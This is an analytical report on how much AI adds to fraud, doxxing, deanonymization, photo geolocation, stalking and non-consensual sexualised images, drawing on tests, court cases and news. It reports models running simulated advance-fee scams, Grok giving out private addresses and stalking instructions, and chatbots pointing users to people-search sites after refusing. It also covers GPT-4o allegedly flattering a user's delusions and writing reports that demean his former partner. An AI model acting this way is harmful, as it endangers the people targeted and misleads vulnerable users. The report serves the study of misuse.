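Fraud losses could stay very high even if chatbots gave poor criminal advice, because fraudsters may already have enough advice. The Montreal callers allegedly used a method that the FTC had described years earlier, and the compounds in Myanmar already had scripts and experienced managers. OpenAI reports that most of the scam activity it disrupted involved "fitting AI into existing scam playbooks". Its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes one group that used ChatGPT for investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation schemes, none of which was new.

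But such groups need a lot of labour, and AI can supply some of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia. Its operators wrote some messages with ChatGPT and left others to an automated chatbot. AISI's scales measure how good a model's advice is, so they would miss most of the value of a chatbot that answers messages all day.

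Two later tests of this kind of work had AI play the offender, and one also had AI play the victim. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, had ten recent models play a seller who offers free furniture online, collects a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Squire used ordinary instructions and did not try to get around the models' safeguards. Each model held 120 conversations in which it also played the buyer, who was trusting in some and wary in others. The buyer paid in 737 of the 1,200 conversations, or 61%.

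Grok 4.7 refused every time, while DeepSeek's model got paid in 104 of its 120 conversations and GPT-6.1 in 90. Claude Opus 5.5 refused or warned the buyer in seven conversations, agreed in 88 that the buyer would pay nothing until the furniture arrived, and collected money in advance in 25. Its refusal rate, the share of harmful requests it declined, would therefore make it look much less safe than it was. Squire recommends scoring models on what happens to the other person's money instead.

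The 61% is far above anything in AISI's results, but the tasks are too different for the gap to show that models have become more dangerous. Chatting about patio furniture is much easier than giving expert advice on every stage of a fraud. The simulated buyers also wanted the furniture, knew that they were in a simulation and had instructions about what would persuade them to pay, so the 61% can't be used to estimate how many real people would pay. The test shows that many models are willing to do the work, but it had no human seller for comparison, so it doesn't show whether they do it better than people.

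A more demanding test produced a much lower figure. Francis, Bright and Gallacher ran 190 simulated romance scams with 19 models, as reported in EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026). An AI agent succeeded if it sent an email that asked for a bank transfer and gave the payment details. Agents did this in 21 runs (11%), all with open models. Closed models are generally at least as capable, so they probably failed because they refused rather than because they lacked the skill.

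Even a mediocre AI scammer could be profitable because its labour costs so little. Squire's 1,200 conversations cost $18.12 for both sides, or about 1.5 cents each. At that price, a $70 delivery fee would pay for more than 4,600 conversations:

$70 ÷ $0.0151 ≈ 4,600

Suppose a human scammer needs five minutes for the same conversation and earns $5.47 an hour, the wage Heiding and colleagues used for a fraudster abroad. Each conversation then costs about 46 cents, so the fee covers only about 150 of them. The human scammer would lose money if fewer than one person in 150 paid, while an AI scammer would lose money only if fewer than one in 4,600 did.

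These figures cover only the conversation. A real fraudster also has to attract thousands of buyers, keep accounts open while victims report them, and move the money without getting caught. Neither test measured the costs of doing this, which could easily exceed the savings on labour.

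## Finding out who someone is and where they live

AI can also save an offender work before any contact with the victim, by finding out who a person is or where they live. In December 2025 the news site Futurism tested whether Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would reveal the home addresses of people who aren't famous. A few days earlier, Grok had apparently posted a media entrepreneur's home address on X, as Wilkins reported in *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy's Home Address*. (Doxxing means revealing someone's private details without their consent.)

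Reporters gave Grok the names of 33 private individuals and asked for their addresses, according to Harrison Dupré in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*. Ten requests returned the person's current home address, seven an old home address and four a work address. In a dozen other cases Grok gave another person's details, often in a list of people with similar names. It frequently added unrequested phone numbers, email addresses and relatives' names. Grok refused only one request outright. The other counts already add up to 33, so at least one count must be approximate or overlap with another.

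Ten out of 33 is 30%, but with so few names the 95% interval runs from roughly 17% to 47%. That range accounts only for chance, not for how the reporters chose the names, which the article doesn't explain. They could check an address only if they already knew the right one. People who have rare names or have lived in one place for years are probably easier to find, so another 33 people could produce quite a different result.

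### Which chatbots refused

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar requests from Futurism on privacy grounds. They also declined to answer questions about how to stalk a former partner, which Grok answered in detail, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Elon Musk's Grok Is Providing Extremely Detailed and Creepy Instructions for Stalking*.

xAI didn't respond when Futurism asked for comment on the address test, and it is unclear whether the company changed anything afterwards. The closest later evidence is one reporter's check on himself in May 2026. Novak (2026), in *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, asked five chatbots for his own phone number. Grok refused, even when he said it was a matter of life and death. ChatGPT gave him a number he had used for many years and, when asked, an old address, apparently from a 2016 document. Claude, Gemini and Perplexity refused to give the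 number.

This reverses the December result for Grok and ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that xAI fixed the problem. Novak is a published journalist, he asked Grok for a phone number rather than an address, and Grok detected that he was asking about himself.

A refusal may not delay an offender for long either. For *Dear Chatbots*, an article for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy organisation, Sherman (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI for "someone's home address" without naming anyone. All four refused. When Sherman then asked where else to look, Gemini named several people-search sites. ChatGPT described such services in general terms and listed ten after one more question. A test that recorded only the first answer would score both chatbots as safe.

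### Data brokers as the baseline

Futurism's screenshots show that at least some of Grok's addresses came from a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal details. Sherman argues that chatbots are adding to a problem that data brokers created. People-search sites copy public records, link them to named people and sell the result for a few dollars or even cents, usually without seriously checking the buyer. Violent people have used these sites for decades to find their victims. *Privacy Without Remedy* (2026), a study of data brokers' compliance with Californian law, mentions assassinations and attempted assassinations in which attackers tracked their targets through people-search profiles.

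People could already find the addresses that Grok gave out. Harrison Dupré accepts this, but points out that people-search databases are crowded and hard to read, and that Grok was good at checking them against social media, workplace websites and school records. If that is right, the uplift is the time and effort Grok saves. To measure it, we would need to know how long the same search takes on a people-search site, what it costs and how often the address is right.

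Neither article reports how many of the 33 people's current addresses such a site would have given, so the Futurism test can't show whether Grok improves someone's chance of finding an address. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site gave the current address for 20 of them at $3 each. Someone looking for one address would save $3 and a few minutes by asking Grok, but would halve their chance of getting the right answer. If the site gave only five, asking Grok would double their chance.

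A proper comparison would need many more names. Researchers would need about 160 for each method to have an 80% chance of telling a 30% success rate from a 45% one at the usual significance level, or somewhat fewer if both methods searched for the same people. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) comes closer to this design. It had models, AI agents and humans profile a person, and recorded refusals, time taken and correct facts. But its subjects were scholars, chosen because so much about them is public, so its results may not apply to finding a private person's home address.

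Saving a few minutes won't matter much to someone determined, who can pay $3 and wait. But AI could increase the number of attempts if people acting on impulse, who might not bother to compare databases, type a name into a free chatbot instead. It could also do so by suggesting searches that users hadn't planned. According to *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Meta AI began prompting Kalie Robins to look into her own family after she shared a video of herself and her daughter singing. This is one family's experience, so it can't show how often such suggestions lead to harm.

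The largest drop in the effort needed to find an address may have come before chatbots. Sherman notes that getting a paper record generally meant knowing roughly where the person lived and visiting a government office. People-search sites require only a name and a small fee, which leaves less effort for AI to save.

The baseline also depends on the country. *When Privacy Becomes a Weapon* (2026) reports interviews with people about doxxing in mainland China. They described attackers who pieced together usernames, old posts and public documents. One person's university listed students' names, awards and activities on its website, and a magazine had printed another's full name and home address. When a phone number or address had no visible source, interviewees generally blamed grey-market data services. Where no cheap, legal site sells finished profiles, attackers have to assemble them from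 fragments, so AI could save them much more work than it saves attackers in the United States, where such sites exist.

### Wrong addresses

An outdated address leads to whoever lives there now. Up to 19 of Grok's 33 responses, seven with old addresses and a dozen about other people, could have sent a stalker to the wrong home. A study that measured only the stalker's success rate would count these as failed attempts and record no harm, even though the people living there could be harmed.

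Chatbots have already caused bystanders milder trouble by mistakenly giving their phone numbers to people who were trying to reach a business. Novak mentions a software developer in Israel who started getting customer-service calls after Gemini gave out his number. A Spanish engineer received at least eight mistaken calls or messages in three months because Gemini and ChatGPT had listed his number for pharmacies and other businesses, according to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number*.

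People-search sites also list old addresses and other people with the same name, so AI adds to this harm only if chatbots make more mistakes than the sites do, or if people trust a chatbot's confident answer more than a long list of possible matches.

### Putting a name to an anonymous account

Finding an address usually starts with a name, and some people protect themselves by posting under an invented one. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can identify these people from what they write.

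The researchers could check the answers only for people whose identity they already knew. They therefore chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their profiles on LinkedIn, a professional networking site. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts, then asked an AI agent with web access to identify the person. It named 251 people and got 226 right. This gives two measures, recall (the share of all targets that it identified) and precision (the share of its answers that were correct):

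recall = 226 ÷ 338 ≈ 67%

precision = 226 ÷ 251 ≈ 90%

The agent did less well with other groups.

| People to identify | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 338 Hacker News users | 67% | 90% |
| Two smaller groups of Reddit users | 25% to 52% | 72% to 90% |
| 33 scientists in published interviews | 27% | 82% |

Lermen and colleagues warn that the Hacker News users were much easier to identify than most people who post under a pseudonym. Someone who links an account to a LinkedIn page isn't trying to hide, and may have mentioned employers and cities freely. The interviews are more realistic in this respect because Anthropic removed identifying details before publishing them, but the researchers had to judge those matches by hand. Scientists also describe projects that appear in published papers, a clue that a nurse or a shop assistant wouldn't leave.

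Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Including failed attempts, each correct identification cost about $1.50 to $6 for Hacker News users and about $4 to $15 for scientists. According to Lermen and colleagues, the agent did in minutes what could take a dedicated human investigator hours, but the hours are an estimate because no investigator took part in the study.

The study compared AI with an older statistical method, which matches lists of attributes such as employers and programming languages. One test started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. A stalker would search in this direction if he knew a woman's name and wanted to read what she wrote anonymously. At 99% precision, AI found 45.1% of the accounts and the older method found 0.1%.

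The gap is very large, but few stalkers would have used the older method. A stalker without AI would read posts and type phrases into a search engine, and the study doesn't measure how often that works. Its comparison is much more relevant to a government or company that wants to unmask thousands of people and can't have someone spend hours on each. Someone fixated on one person may be willing to spend those hours, since stalking can go on for years.

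Lermen and colleagues argue that AI mainly lowers the cost of identifying someone, because it relies on clues that a skilled investigator would also recognise. But most stalkers aren't skilled investigators, so AI could also let them identify people they couldn't have identified themselves, much as it helped novices more than experts to write phishing emails.

Every LinkedIn profile in that test also had an account to find, whereas a stalker doesn't know whether his target has one. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 women have an account on a forum. An AI tool correctly finds 45 of them, and wrongly picks out an account for 2% of the 900 women who have none, which is 18 mistakes. (These numbers are invented.) The precision is then:

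45 ÷ (45 + 18) ≈ 71%

More than a quarter of the matches would point to a stranger's account. An attacker can avoid most of these mistakes by accepting only the most confident matches, but will then find fewer people. In tests on Reddit accounts where only one target in 10,000 had an account to find, about 9% of those accounts could still be found when 90% of the accepted matches were correct.

The more someone has written, the easier they are to identify, so an account used once and abandoned is much safer than one kept for years. In another test, the researchers tried to match people's posts in a general film forum on Reddit with their posts in specialist ones. At 90% precision, AI matched 3.1% of the people who had mentioned only one film in both places, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

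### Locating a photograph

AI can also estimate where someone took a photo from the buildings, plants and signs in it. *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models with 268 people without special experience. The researchers took 500 photos around California, including selfies and pictures of homes, and removed nothing from the scenes. An answer counted as precise if it was within 564 metres, the distance that Californian privacy law uses to define a precise location.

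| Who answered | Within 564 m | Median error | Gave a usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without experience | 6.0% | 37 km | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 17.4% | 4.4 km | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.7% | 4.6 km | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 5.3% | 30 km | 24% |

The two best models were precise about three times as often as the people. The median errors make the models look somewhat more accurate than they were, because they exclude photos for which a model gave no usable answer.

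A model can be precise in this sense without finding someone's home. A circle with a radius of 564 metres covers one square kilometre, which in a suburb could hold a thousand houses. The models were also less accurate on pictures of homes than on pictures of people in public places, and least accurate on pictures of people at home.

These models are now old. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 525 ordinary outdoor photos from around the world, without famous landmarks. Gemini 3 Flash placed 25.7% of them within one kilometre of where they were taken, at about 17 cents a photo, or 67 cents for each success. But an offender wouldn't know which answers were right, and the study doesn't compare the models with people.

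Whether models beat people at working out where an image was taken depends greatly on the people's skill. *GeoAgent* (2026) tested six volunteers, all beginners or intermediate players of GeoGuessr, a game in which players work out a location from street-level images. Their average errors ranged from 1,720 to 3,751 km, and leading models did better. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 models with finalists at the game's world championship. The better finalist in each round averaged 4,770 points out of 5,000, while the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352. Those scores correspond to misses of about 70 km and 207 km. Conditions differed, as players had one minute and a map, while models had up to 40 steps and no map. Even so, a model that greatly helps beginners might not help champions at all.

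Offenders could also use image-search tools such as Google Lens to work out where a photo was taken before chatbots could do it. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that Lens outperformed most of the chatbots in 500 tests run by the investigative group Bellingcat in June 2025. ChatGPT's best model at the time did better than Lens, so how much a chatbot added over the existing tool depended on which one the offender chose.

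A patient person can also locate someone from very little information. In 2019 a stalker found the Japanese singer Ena Matsuoka using a reflection in her eyes in a selfie. Luo and colleagues imitated the case by testing reasoning models on photos of reflections in cars and glass. On average, the models located only 3.5% of these photos precisely. However, Matsuoka's stalker may have failed with many other photos first.

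### Former partners and strangers

None of these studies involved real stalkers, so we can only infer which offenders gain most by considering what each already knows. A stranger may have only a name, a username or a photo, and each of these tools turns one of those into more dangerous information. A former partner usually knows where the victim lives, so an address finder helps him only after she moves.

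Once she has moved, changed her number and stopped talking to mutual friends, he has to find her address just as a stranger would, but he can use the tools much better because of what he already knows about her. He knows her age, her relatives and her previous addresses, so he can tell her from people with the same name and discard an address she left years ago. Confusing people with the same name and giving old addresses were the two most common kinds of error in Grok's answers. He can also identify her anonymous account from a story that only a few people know, or from a photo of her dog. He could therefore succeed more often than a stranger using the same chatbot.

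A stalker may gain little from asking a chatbot for an address in the first weeks after his target moves. A people-search site can sell the new address only after some record of it exists, and until then a chatbot that draws on the site will repeat the old one. Recent posts and photos don't have this delay, so after a move they may be a bigger risk than an address search.

Without a chatbot or a people-search site, a former partner often has to ask the victim's friends or family where she is. A friend can refuse to answer and phone to warn her. She gets no such warning when the former partner uses a chatbot, but the same is true of a people-search site.

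## Three stalking cases in court

James Florence knew the women he stalked, and he had harassed them for about 15 years before he made his first chatbot. His case and two others show uses of AI in stalking that go beyond finding an address. The evidence is strongest for Florence, who admitted in detail what he did with AI. Brett Dadig pleaded guilty to stalking 11 women, but the account of the chatbot's role comes from an indictment. The claims in *Doe v. OpenAI* are the plaintiff's allegations in a civil lawsuit.

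### One offender, before and after chatbots

In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), Florence, who lived in Massachusetts, admitted seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child sexual abuse material. He began around the end of 2008 with anonymous messages on the social network MySpace. By 2011 he was pasting victims' faces onto other women's nude bodies and opening Facebook accounts in their names. In 2012 he used one of his fake accounts to publish a victim's address and phone number. He also broke into victims' real accounts and stole their underwear.

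A cyberstalker targeted more than a dozen women and used 62 accounts on nearly 30 platforms, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025). A federal judge sentenced him to nine years in prison in July 2025.

Late in the stalking, between about September 2023 and July 2024, Florence set up at least three chatbots on two platforms, all posing as the woman court papers call Victim 1. He gave them her personal and professional details. A stranger who asked one of them where she lived could get her real home address and an invitation to come over.

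Florence had harassed the same woman for years without chatbots, so his case allows a rough before-and-after comparison within one offender.

| Period | What Florence did to Victim 1 |
|---|---|
| Late 2017 | Posted an advertisement for casual sex that seemed to come from her |
| By 2020 | Used several Twitter accounts to send her photos of her own underwear |
| By February 2023 | Posted doctored nude images with her driving licence, phone number and home address |
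| May 2023 | Posted her addresses and account passwords on public websites |
| June 2023 to April 2024 | Opened at least seven Reddit accounts with her name and pictures |
| September 2023 to July 2024 | Ran at least three chatbots that posed as her |

Florence had published the victim's address, and strangers had begun contacting her, before the chatbots were involved. After the early-2023 postings, unknown people threatened to send the images to her colleagues or students unless she met their demands, which included making sexual images for them.

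Unlike a web page, which shows every visitor the same text, a chatbot can answer questions in the victim's name at any hour and might persuade a hesitant stranger to visit. Florence could have impersonated her himself from a fake account, but only with a few people at a time. Any uplift would therefore appear in how many strangers contacted her, or in how many came to her home believing she had invited them.

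By August 2024, Victim 1 had received dozens of distressing texts, emails and calls from unknown people. Florence's admissions don't link any of them to a chatbot. A monthly count of these contacts would not isolate the chatbots' effect, because Florence was also running the Reddit accounts in those months. Records from the two chatbot platforms would be more useful, since they could show how many people talked to the chatbots and how often the chatbots gave out her address.

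The comparison shows that Florence needed no AI for most of what he did. The chatbots ran for less than a year of his 16-year campaign and impersonated one of the seven women in the charges. It is less clear how much he used AI for images. The U.S. Attorney's Office in Boston describes thousands of "fake, AI-generated, or photoshopped" pictures, but the agreed statement mentions only digital alteration, and some of the pictures are more than a decade older than today's image generators.

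Florence was also an unusually capable offender. He had worked in information technology for ten years at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, and knew how to hide his identity online. He had a data-aggregation website alert him when the biographical details of two of the women changed. Someone who can't edit a photograph or run a dozen false accounts might gain much more from AI than he did.

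### What Dadig said about ChatGPT

Brett Dadig, a 31-year-old from near Pittsburgh, ran a podcast in which he complained about women and talked about finding a wife. In March 2026 he pleaded guilty to 11 counts of cyberstalking, interstate stalking and interstate threats, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office (*Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking*, 2026). He harassed 11 women from five states between May and November 2025. He turned up at their homes and workplaces, posted their pictures and locations, and talked about breaking their jaws and fingers. He also violated the protection orders that two of the women obtained against him.

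WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026) reported on 21 October that a judge had sentenced him to nearly four years in prison, within the guideline range of 41 to 51 months that TribLive had reported after his plea.

Dadig's plea establishes that he stalked the women, but not what ChatGPT contributed. Ward's *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior* describes how prosecutors drew on Dadig's podcast, where he called the chatbot his "therapist" and "best friend". He claimed it had encouraged him to continue the podcast because "haters" would bring in money. Court Watch, which covers court filings, reports that he also said ChatGPT had told him to keep messaging women and to go where the "wife type" gathers, such as athletic communities. Prosecutors wrote that he "viewed ChatGPT's responses as encouragement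 to continue his harassing behavior".

That sentence describes how Dadig interpreted the replies, not what they contained. He chose which ones to repeat on a show where it suited him to present the chatbot as supportive. It is also unclear whether he had told ChatGPT that gyms had banned him and that women had gone to court for protection. Advice to look for a partner at a gym is ordinary, but it becomes dangerous when the person giving it knows, or ought to know, about the bans.

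The U.S. Attorney's Office's announcement of the indictment, *Whitehall Borough Resident Charged with Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking and Threats* (2025), went a little further and described Dadig as "relying on advice" from a chatbot when he tried to meet women at gyms, though he might well have gone to gyms without it.

His illness is another possible explanation. His lawyer, Christopher Capozzi, told the court that Dadig had bipolar disorder and had been hospitalised in Florida three times in the autumn of 2025. Capozzi said Dadig had been severely depressed for much of 2024 and then became manic, with compulsive travel and grandiose thinking. A defence lawyer has good reason to stress this before sentencing, but mania would fit much of what Dadig did. It could have produced both the stalking and the long conversations with ChatGPT, in which case the two would have appeared together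 even if the chatbot had no effect on the stalking.

It could also have made him unusually receptive to flattery, in which case ChatGPT might have prolonged a campaign that the illness began. Prolonging a stalking campaign can do a great deal of harm. According to the indictment, one of the women moved out of her home, lost sleep and worked fewer hours because she was afraid he would come to her workplace. If Dadig would have stopped a month earlier without the chatbot, the uplift is everything he did in that extra month. To estimate it, researchers would need to know at least when he began confiding in ChatGPT and how ill he was before and after.

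### Doe v. OpenAI

An anonymous San Francisco woman sued OpenAI on 9 April 2026 over her former boyfriend's use of ChatGPT. The *Complaint* (2026), filed by her law firm, Edelson PC, alleges that he became convinced he had found a cure for sleep apnoea, and that GPT-4o, the model he was using, reinforced this belief and supported his fear that powerful people were watching him. When she urged him in July 2025 to see a mental health professional, he replied that ChatGPT had rated him "a level 10 in sanity".

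Doe alleges that after she ended the relationship, he had GPT-4o write dozens of reports about her in the style of clinical assessments. One gave him an "integrity score" of 96% and her 26%. He sent such material to her family, friends, managers and business contacts. By the end of December he was leaving voicemails that threatened her with injury.

Doe's evidence is stronger for the reports than for the delusions. She has copies of documents and emails that he sent her, but when she sued she had no access to his conversations with ChatGPT. She used those documents, his own descriptions and the changes in his behaviour to infer how the chatbot affected his thinking. The complaint describes the reports as based on his one-sided accusations. If the accusations were his, GPT-4o mainly made the reports look clinical and increased their number.

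That could still be a lot. A man without AI can write hostile letters to his former girlfriend's employer, but he probably wouldn't write dozens of long reports with scores and headings, and readers might dismiss his letters sooner. Doe told OpenAI that humiliating her in this way "would have been impossible otherwise". Her former boyfriend's emails to the company support her point about volume. He wrote of the scientific papers he was producing with ChatGPT, "I'm writing them so fast I don't even have time to read."

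By contrast, ChatGPT added almost nothing to one of the most frightening incidents in the complaint. On 31 December he used it to encode a message suggesting that Doe might be dead, and sent the encoded text to her and her family. Free websites can do the same in seconds.

The lawsuit also concerns what OpenAI's staff did. On 28 August 2025 the company deactivated the man's account for activity it labelled "Mass Casualty Weapons", and it rejected his appeal the same day. The next day it restored the account and apologised. Doe alleges that a human reviewer decided to restore the account even though it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". But she knows of that title from a screenshot the man sent her around 25 September, almost four weeks later, which doesn't establish that the conversation existed when the reviewer looked.

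Nathan Mubasher, a lawyer, told the Daily Journal that the most striking claim in the complaint was the decision to restore the account, "not the AI behavior". If he is right, even a thorough test of the model would have missed the most serious failure, which was how the company handled a warning.

OpenAI said it was reviewing the filing and had "identified and suspended relevant user accounts", according to Futurism's *Stalker's Best Friend*. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI also said it had worked with mental health clinicians to improve ChatGPT's responses in sensitive moments.

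Doe and OpenAI disagree about when the company knew. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. Doe says she reported him on 13 November 2025 and received a reply the next day calling her report "extremely serious and troubling". If that reply is genuine, OpenAI's support staff had heard from her nearly five months before the suspension.

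On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give the chat logs to Doe's lawyers by 17 April. The order was temporary and did not decide whether her allegations were true. A San Francisco court had already grouped together twelve other lawsuits alleging psychological harm from ChatGPT, including claims that it reinforced delusions, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

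The criminal case doesn't settle the stalking claims either. Police arrested the man in January 2026, and he faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. The court found him unfit to stand trial, then ordered his release in April because the state had not moved him to a mental health facility in time. In filings quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), Doe mentions a separate arrest warrant for electronic harassment and stalking.

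The chat logs could show whether he or GPT-4o first described Doe as an abuser and whether the chatbot ever advised him to leave her alone, but not what he would have done without it.

### Encouragement and the tests that miss it

In these cases, AI carries out the harassment, produces material for it, or encourages the offender. Uplift has to be measured differently for each.

| Route | Example | What to compare with and without AI |
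|---|---|---|
| Carrying out harassment | Florence's chatbots talked to strangers as Victim 1 | How many strangers contact or visit the victim |
| Producing material | GPT-4o allegedly wrote clinical-style reports about Doe | How much material the offender sends, and how people react to it |
| Encouraging the offender | Dadig said ChatGPT urged him to continue | Whether the offender starts, how long he continues and how far he goes |

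Producing material is the easiest of the three routes to document, because the material survives. James Strahler, who used AI in this way, received 15 years in the first sentencing under the Take It Down Act, a US law against publishing intimate images without consent. Cole (2026), in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports that his crimes involved threats of violence as well as real and AI-generated sexual images. The length of the sentence is therefore a poor measure of how much harm the AI images added.

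Most misuse tests measure whether a model helps someone carry out a crime or produce material for one. In AISI's and Squire's fraud tests, for example, the researchers decided in advance what the offender wanted, so a model could get a bad score for helping him but not for making him want it more.

Refusal rates miss encouragement for a similar reason. When Dadig asked ChatGPT what his future wife would be like, it had no obvious reason to refuse. The danger came from how the replies fitted with everything else he was doing, which a test that scores one answer at a time can't detect.

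Researchers could test whether a model encourages stalking by simulating long conversations in which a user grows fixated on a former partner. They would record whether the model endorses his view of her, suggests contacting her, or advises him to stop and get help. How much encouragement they attributed to AI would depend heavily on the baseline, since a sensible friend might tell him to leave her alone, while an online forum of angry men might push him further than any chatbot. Because the user is simulated, the test would show what a model tends to write, but not how a real person would react.

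A natural experiment could get closer to real behaviour. According to Court Watch, in August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users and flatter them. The company moved everyone to GPT-5, then restored GPT-4o almost immediately after complaints. OpenAI could compare what the same people wrote about former partners before, during and after the switch. GPT-4o was unavailable only briefly, though, and many users were upset about losing it, which could have changed what they wrote.

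Court Watch also cites Wired magazine's estimate, based on OpenAI's figures, that about 560,000 people a week may send ChatGPT messages that indicate mania or psychosis. The estimate gives some idea of how many vulnerable people a flattering chatbot could reach, but not of how many are fixated on someone or whether the replies make them worse.

### Why some cases become known

One well-documented case is enough to show that AI can contribute to stalking in a given way. Florence's admissions establish that a stalker can use chatbots to impersonate a victim. The evidence that chatbots encourage stalkers is weaker, because it rests on Dadig's own account and Doe's allegations. The three cases cannot show how often AI contributes in any given way.

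The three cases are also an unusual sample, because all three men made their use of AI visible. Florence put his chatbots on platforms open to strangers. Dadig talked about ChatGPT on a podcast, and Doe's former boyfriend sent her ChatGPT's reports and copied her into his emails to OpenAI. If a man privately asks a chatbot how to word a message to his ex-wife, she can't tell from the message that he used one.

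Some cases surface because the AI company reports them. Darren Zhou, a former financial analyst in Florida, used ChatGPT to plan his ex-girlfriend's murder, and OpenAI alerted the FBI, according to CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia* (2026). He reached a plea deal on charges that included cyberstalking. If he had used an open model on his own computer, no company would have seen the conversations. Known cases may therefore over-represent the big commercial chatbots.

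Incident databases, which collect reports of harm from AI, have these biases and others. The AI Incident Database, for example, relies heavily on news coverage. A stalking case usually gets into it only if the victim reports the stalking, someone discovers that AI was used, and a journalist considers the case worth a story. Most stalking victims don't go to the police, so most cases don't meet the first condition.

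Growing news interest alone can also make cases appear to rise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI plays a part in 2,000 stalking cases every year. If journalists cover one in 500 of them in the first year and one in 100 in the second, the number of cases added to the database rises from 4 to 20, even though the actual number of cases is the same.

Futurism writes that Doe's case is "not an outlier" and cites Dadig's in support. The second case shows that Doe's allegations aren't unique, but two cases can't establish a rate. Stalking is common enough that many stalkers will also happen to use chatbots. If there were 3.4 million victims, as in the 2019 survey, and a third of stalkers used a chatbot for any purpose, more than 1.1 million cases would involve a chatbot user, even if no chatbot had affected any of them.

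Official data don't yet provide a better count. The 2019 survey predates public chatbots, and the FBI's count depends on victims mentioning AI. Victim surveys could ask about fake images or automated messages, but a victim usually can't know whether a chatbot encouraged her stalker.

Police who already search stalkers' phones could record whether each offender had discussed the victim with a chatbot, even when the answer is no. The records would show what share of these offenders had done so, instead of only the striking examples. Researchers could then compare the stalkers with people who went through an equally bitter separation but left their former partner alone. If the stalkers had talked to chatbots about their former partners much more often, encouragement from chatbots would become a more plausible cause, although people who are already obsessed may simply talk more about their former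 partner to everyone, including chatbots.

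## Sexualised images of real people on X

In the last days of December 2025, users of X began replying to other people's photos and asking Grok to undress whoever was in them. Grok's account posted the altered pictures in the same thread, where anyone could see them. A stalker such as Florence could already make fake nude images of his victims, but nobody can tell from a court case how common that is. On X, outsiders could count the pictures and compare the numbers before, during and after the weeks when anyone could make them for free.

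### From launch to restriction

The dates in the table come mainly from Harrison Dupré's *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images* (2026) and *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 December 2025 | Elon Musk announces that X users can edit images with Grok, including other people's |
| 28 to 31 December | Requests to undress women and girls take off |
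| 31 December | Musk shares a Grok picture of himself in a bikini |
| 2 January 2026 | French prosecutors promise to investigate, and India gives X 72 hours to report on its countermeasures |
| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026 |
| 8 to 9 January | X limits the Grok account's image tools to paying subscribers |
| 11 to 12 January | Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opens an investigation |
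| 14 January | X says it has stopped the Grok account from putting real people in revealing clothing, and California's attorney general opens an investigation |

Accounts differ on some details. Harrison Dupré writes that Malaysia and Indonesia blocked X itself, and Holyrood, a Scottish political magazine, dates the feature's launch to 29 December.

Early in 2026 the European Commission also opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. An EU ban on AI tools for digitally undressing people took effect in the first week of December 2026, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

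### How many images

The two best-known estimates come from multiplying the share of sexualised images in a sample by the total number of images Grok posted. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) took the total from an analytics company that collects posts on X. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images. It counted an image as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual.

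Other researchers counted different things. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), an earlier AI Forensics report, used an AI model to search 20,000 images for people in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) reports a 24-hour count of "sexually suggestive or nudifying" images by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh.

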